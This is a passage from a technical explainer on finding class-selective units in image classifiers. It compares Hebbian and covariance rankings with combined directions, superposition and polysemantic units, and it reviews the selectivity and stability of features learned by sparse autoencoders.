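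Activations in an image classifier don't meet the first of these conditions. They are never negative, so their patterns needn't be nearly at right angles to each other. For example, two long lists of random values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, while lists at right angles would have a cosine of 0. Photographs of dogs also resemble one another, so they aren't independent stimuli.

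A Hebbian search of a trained classifier doesn't test the theory that Hebbian learning forms concept cells. In the theory, the Hebbian rule changes a neuron's incoming weights, which determine what the neuron responds to. The search leaves those weights as backpropagation set them, so each unit responds to every photograph as it did before. Even a network with random filters would have a top-ranked dog unit, so a high association score is not evidence that the network has formed a concept cell. To show that Hebbian learning forms such cells in image classifiers, researchers would have to train the filters with a Hebbian rule and then test the units' responses to photographs not used in training.

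## Could a combination of units be more selective than any single one?

A network with no dog unit may still separate dogs from everything else if we read several units together. The Hebbian ranking scores each unit alone, so when we use it we assume that single units are the right things to inspect. We can instead look for a *direction*, which is a weighted combination of units. Like a single unit or a probe's prediction, a direction gives one number per photograph. A single unit is a direction with one weight set to 1 and all the others set to 0.

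### Two overlapping units

Suppose unit 1 responds to snouts and unit 2 to floppy ears, and each dog photograph prominently shows at least one of these features. The activations in this example are invented.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four dogs | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Four cats | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |

Each unit responds more to some cats than to some dogs, and the best threshold on either unit alone classifies six of the eight photographs correctly. The sum of the two units' responses is 6 for every dog and 3 for every cat, so any threshold between 3 and 6 classifies all eight correctly.

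The covariance rule already gives this direction. The mean activations are (3, 3) for dogs and (1.5, 1.5) for cats, and the rule's scores are proportional to the difference, (1.5, 1.5), which weights the two units equally. In general, the full list of covariance scores is a direction parallel to the line between the two class means. Using the list only to rank individual units discards this combination.

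By the rule's own measure, no single unit can beat the combination. Let **m**₁ and **m**₀ be the lists of mean activations in and outside the class, and let d be a direction whose squared weights add up to 1. The largest gap between the class means along any such direction is

$$\max_{d}\; d\cdot(\mathbf m_1-\mathbf m_0)=\sqrt{\sum_j (m_{1j}-m_{0j})^2}$$

and the direction of the covariance scores reaches it. If each of 512 units has a mean difference of 0.1, the gap is 0.1 for the best unit and about 2.3 for the combination. When the units vary independently and equally within each class, the spread along the combination is no wider than the spread of one unit, so the classes are about 23 times better separated. Shared influences reduce the benefit, which is why the probe did better than the covariance scores in the earlier brightness example.

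A selective direction is also weaker evidence than a selective unit, because there are so many directions to choose from. With 512 units, some direction and threshold will perfectly separate almost any 513 photographs, however they are labelled. A fair comparison therefore requires choosing the direction on one set of photographs and measuring its selectivity on another.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

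Some units respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls such units polysemantic. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes one in a model that handles images and text. The unit was most active where a picture contained circles, squares, pink or red, and its activation stayed low across pictures with none of these.

A unit that responds to dogs and car bumpers would look selective for dogs in a Hebbian search that compares dogs only with cats.

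One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more features than it has units by giving features overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a snout or the colour red. The usual statement of the hypothesis comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which credits earlier papers with the idea.

The four-unit code from the previous section shows how a combination of units can be more selective than any single one. Each animal activates two of the four units, and there are six possible pairs, so the code can also represent a lynx and a hare.

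| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fox | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wolf | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lynx | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hare | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance score for "dog", without the shared factor | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

If the six animals are equally common, units 1 and 2 tie for first place in the dog ranking, but only a third of the images that activate either one show a dog. But if we use the four scores as weights, the total is 1.2 for a dog, −1.2 for a cat and 0 for the other four animals. A researcher who looked only at the top units would wrongly conclude that the network has no clean signal for dogs.

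Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. In one experiment, a network had to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

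This works when features are rare. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a value of 1 also gives a value of 0.31 on each neighbour, which a threshold can remove. Problems arise when several features occur together, but if each of the five is absent 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 8 per cent of inputs.

Superposition is plausible in VGG19 because its last convolutional layer has fewer units than there are classes. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results extend to real networks. A polysemantic unit doesn't prove superposition either. A network with two units can store just two features along the diagonals between the units, which makes both units polysemantic even though there are enough units for each feature to have its own.

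### Why the units' own axes may be special

There is still a good argument for inspecting individual units. Each unit in a convolutional layer separately sets its total to zero if it is negative, a step called rectification. Suppose two units have totals of 3 and −3. Rectification turns these into 3 and 0. If the network instead rectified their sum and difference, 0 and 6, neither number would change, and converting back would give 3 and −3. The result therefore depends on which axes the network rectifies along.

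Without rectification, we could replace the two units with their sum and difference and undo the change in the next layer, so there would be no reason to prefer one description over another. Elhage and colleagues say that rectification gives a layer a *privileged basis*, meaning that it encourages features to line up with units during training, though they stress that it doesn't guarantee this. They give the units of convolutional networks as an example.

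Comparisons between separately trained networks support the argument. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared copies of ResNet20, a small relative of ResNet50, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. The copies matched each other significantly better unit by unit than after a random rotation of the axes, and the match got steadily worse as the rotation increased. If the units were arbitrary, rotation would have made no difference. Zhou and colleagues' ablations of single units and random directions also support the argument.

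Single channels can also be selective in networks that never see a class label. *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) examined 512 channels in the middle of a convolutional network trained to remove noise from images. The channels fell roughly into two groups, one that responded to a small fraction of images and one that responded to most.

However, these results compare units with arbitrary directions, so the best directions may still beat the units. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found directions in convolutional networks that were more intuitively meaningful than single units, using an automated measure checked against human judgements. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found that the units' axes in language models carry information that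 a random rotation destroys, but that some rotations match other systems better. The paper also distinguishes recurrence from interpretability, since an axis may recur across networks without having a meaning that people can recognise.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The covariance rule needs a label before it can produce a direction. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of a frozen network as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given image, and then to rebuild the original activations from that list. With u now standing for the list of all the units' activations, the usual form is

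$$f=\max\big(0,\;W_e(u-b)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat u=W_d f+b$$

Here f is the list of feature activations, û is the reconstruction, and the matrices W and constants b are what the autoencoder learns. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\|u-\hat u\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features, with λ setting the balance. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest features. The list is usually *overcomplete*, meaning it has more features than the layer has units.

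For the six animals, the autoencoder could learn six features, each of which adds the two units for its animal and subtracts 1. For a dog, the dog feature is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and every other feature is 0. Copying the four units would also allow a perfect reconstruction, but the penalty discourages it. If each feature's direction has length 1, the penalty for a dog is 2 with copied units and only 1.41 with a single dog feature. The solution fails when a dog and a cat appear together, because all four units are then active, which activates all six features. The method, like superposition, therefore relies on features being rare.

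To rank the features by class, a researcher runs the Hebbian procedure with f in place of u. In a convolutional layer, the autoencoder produces a value for each feature at every position, so each feature has a map to pool, just as a unit does. The label v can also be replaced with other data, such as brain activity. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, matched features to small regions of the human visual cortex by standardising both sets of responses to the same photographs and taking their cosine similarity, which is the correlation score with a region's activity as v.

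The choice of score matters as much for features as for units. *SALVE* (2025) trained an autoencoder on the averaged channels of a ResNet-18 and ranked features by the absolute value of their mean activation on a class. This score is the simple Hebbian rule with the sign ignored, and it has the same bias towards features that are always active.

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a feature is active in the class with how often it is active overall:

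$$\text{PMI}=\log\frac{P(\text{active}\mid\text{class})}{P(\text{active})}=\log\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{share of images in the class}}$$

The second form follows from Bayes' rule if a feature counts as above the threshold whenever it is active. For a given class, this score ranks features by precision and ignores recall. Unit D from the Hebbian example, which responds to one dog in four and nothing else, would tie for first with the perfect unit C.

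### Are the features more selective than the units?

The most detailed comparison is *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). It trained autoencoders on the activations of CLIP, a transformer, for ImageNet photographs. The largest autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the layer had units, and about 20 features were active per image. The monosemanticity score of a unit or feature is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate it. The paper measured similarity with a separate vision model, DINOv2.

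The best original unit in each layer scored 0.01. In autoencoders with no more features than the layer had units, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of autoencoder. The wide autoencoders reached 1.00, but their extra width is only part of the explanation, since about 90 per cent of the features in an autoencoder as wide as the last layer also scored higher than the original units. To check the score, 71 people looked at 1,000 pairs of image sets and chose the set that seemed more focused on one thing. They agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time.

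The gap looks smaller on closer inspection. The average for the last layer rose from 0.01 to 0.23 in an autoencoder four times as wide, so a typical feature is far from the best one. When similarity was measured with a version of CLIP instead of DINOv2, the same averages were 0.48 and 0.62. The original units also had almost identical scores, which suggests that each score was simply the average similarity of two random photographs. This is probably because the score rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A unit with positive and negative activations then gets a weight near one half on a typical image, even if it responds sharply to one class at the top of its range. Some of the difference would then reflect how rarely features are active rather than how coherent their images are.

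The choice of layers matters more for VGG19 and ResNet50. These autoencoders worked on CLIP's residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, and on its final projection. Elhage and colleagues give a transformer's residual stream as a typical example of a space without a privileged basis. There was little reason to expect its axes to be meaningful, so the autoencoders' advantage over them is little evidence that autoencoders would also beat rectified convolutional channels.

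There is less evidence for such channels. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on the early layers of a convolutional classifier from the GoogLeNet family. Earlier researchers had found units that detect curves at particular angles, but some angles had no unit. Some of the features the autoencoders learned detect curves at those missing angles. One known unit responded to curves at two very different angles, and the autoencoder split it mainly into a feature for each angle and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty on active features, the third feature became weaker and the other two stronger. We would expect this if the unit had been polysemantic, but Gorton calls the work a very early report and didn't measure how common such cases are.

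*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used random samples instead of chosen examples. In a small automated test on generated pictures, 100 features scored as substantially more interpretable than 100 units. Neither this test nor Gorton's examples measure how well a feature picks out a class, so they don't show whether an autoencoder would find a better dog detector in VGG19 than the best unit.

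Even among learned features, a class may correspond to a combination rather than a single feature. *Line of Sight* (2025) took directions that steer a vision–language model from one ImageNet class towards another and approximated them with an autoencoder's features. A good approximation took fewer than 100 features, far fewer than a random direction needs, and approximations with as few as 20 steered the model about as well as the original directions.

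### Do the class labels hold on new photographs?

Stępień and colleagues tested whether a ranking of features by class holds on different images. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on CLIP's ImageNet embeddings, each with 16,384 features, and used PMI to list the classes associated with each feature. They made separate lists from the training and validation photographs and measured their agreement by F1. They also used the training lists to classify the validation photographs directly. Their own method, ClasSAE, learns the links between features and classes during training.

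| Autoencoder | Agreement between lists (F1) | Accuracy over 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (penalty on active features) | 0.68 | 76.0% |
| JumpReLU | 0.46 | 67.8% |
| BatchTopK | 0.35 | 0.2% |
| TopK | 0.18 | 61.1% |
| Matryoshka | 0.18 | 0.2% |
| ClasSAE, "hard" version | 0.85 | 78.9% |

A feature's label from one set of photographs is therefore often wrong for another, and how often depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the validation set has only 50 photographs per class and many features are rarely active. When the researchers shuffled the class labels before training ClasSAE, agreement fell to 0.01, so its high score depends on real classes. But ClasSAE uses labels to shape its features, so it is less useful for finding out what a network represents without such guidance.

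The images that activate a feature most strongly aren't enough to establish what it means either. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that these images explain a feature only when it responds to something in a particular place in the image, and that some features in vision transformers don't respond this way.

### Stability and completeness

Retraining an autoencoder can change its features. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) trained autoencoders on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed, and paired up the most similar features. The average cosine similarity between paired features was about 0.5. The paper interprets this, as a first approximation, to mean that half the concepts reappear and the other half are new. The average would also be 0.5 if every feature's direction had changed by 60 degrees.

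The paper's remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, built each feature from averages of real activations, which appeared to make the results much more stable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the stability came from starting every run with the same features. They measured the distance between the features of two runs on DINOv2, where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.43 for ordinary autoencoders with random starts, 0.24 for archetypal ones, and 0.07 for ordinary ones with a shared start. In a language model, two runs of archetypal autoencoders with random starts converged more slowly than two runs of ordinary ones. The argument about the cause is convincing, though the vision test used only photographs of rabbits.

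Longer training may not remove this instability. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that it didn't in language models, and that some features with plausible explanations failed to reappear with a new seed. It is somewhat reassuring that a large subset of features did reappear, and that this subset nearly vanished when the underlying model had random weights. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes tying each feature's encoding weights to its decoding weights, which made separate runs more alike.

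The features also miss some of the variance in the activations. With about 20 active features per image, the reconstructions in the CLIP study captured 64 to 79 per cent of it. The ordinary autoencoders that Stępień and colleagues trained captured 90 to 99 per cent, but most used about 380 active features per image, which makes each image harder to explain. In those autoencoders, 29 to 62 per cent of the features never responded to any validation photograph.

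A related problem is *absorption*, which Stępień and colleagues cite from work on language models. A general feature can stop responding to inputs that a more specific feature represents. For example, an autoencoder might learn a "dog" feature that does not respond to huskies because a husky feature already represents them. The dog feature would then have high precision and poor recall, much like the Monarch unit at its highest activations, and its top images would not reveal that it misses huskies.

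Because autoencoder training is unstable, a Hebbian search may find different top features for "dog" in two autoencoders trained on the same layer. Covariance scores for the original units require no second round of training, so the same network and photographs always give the same ranking and direction.
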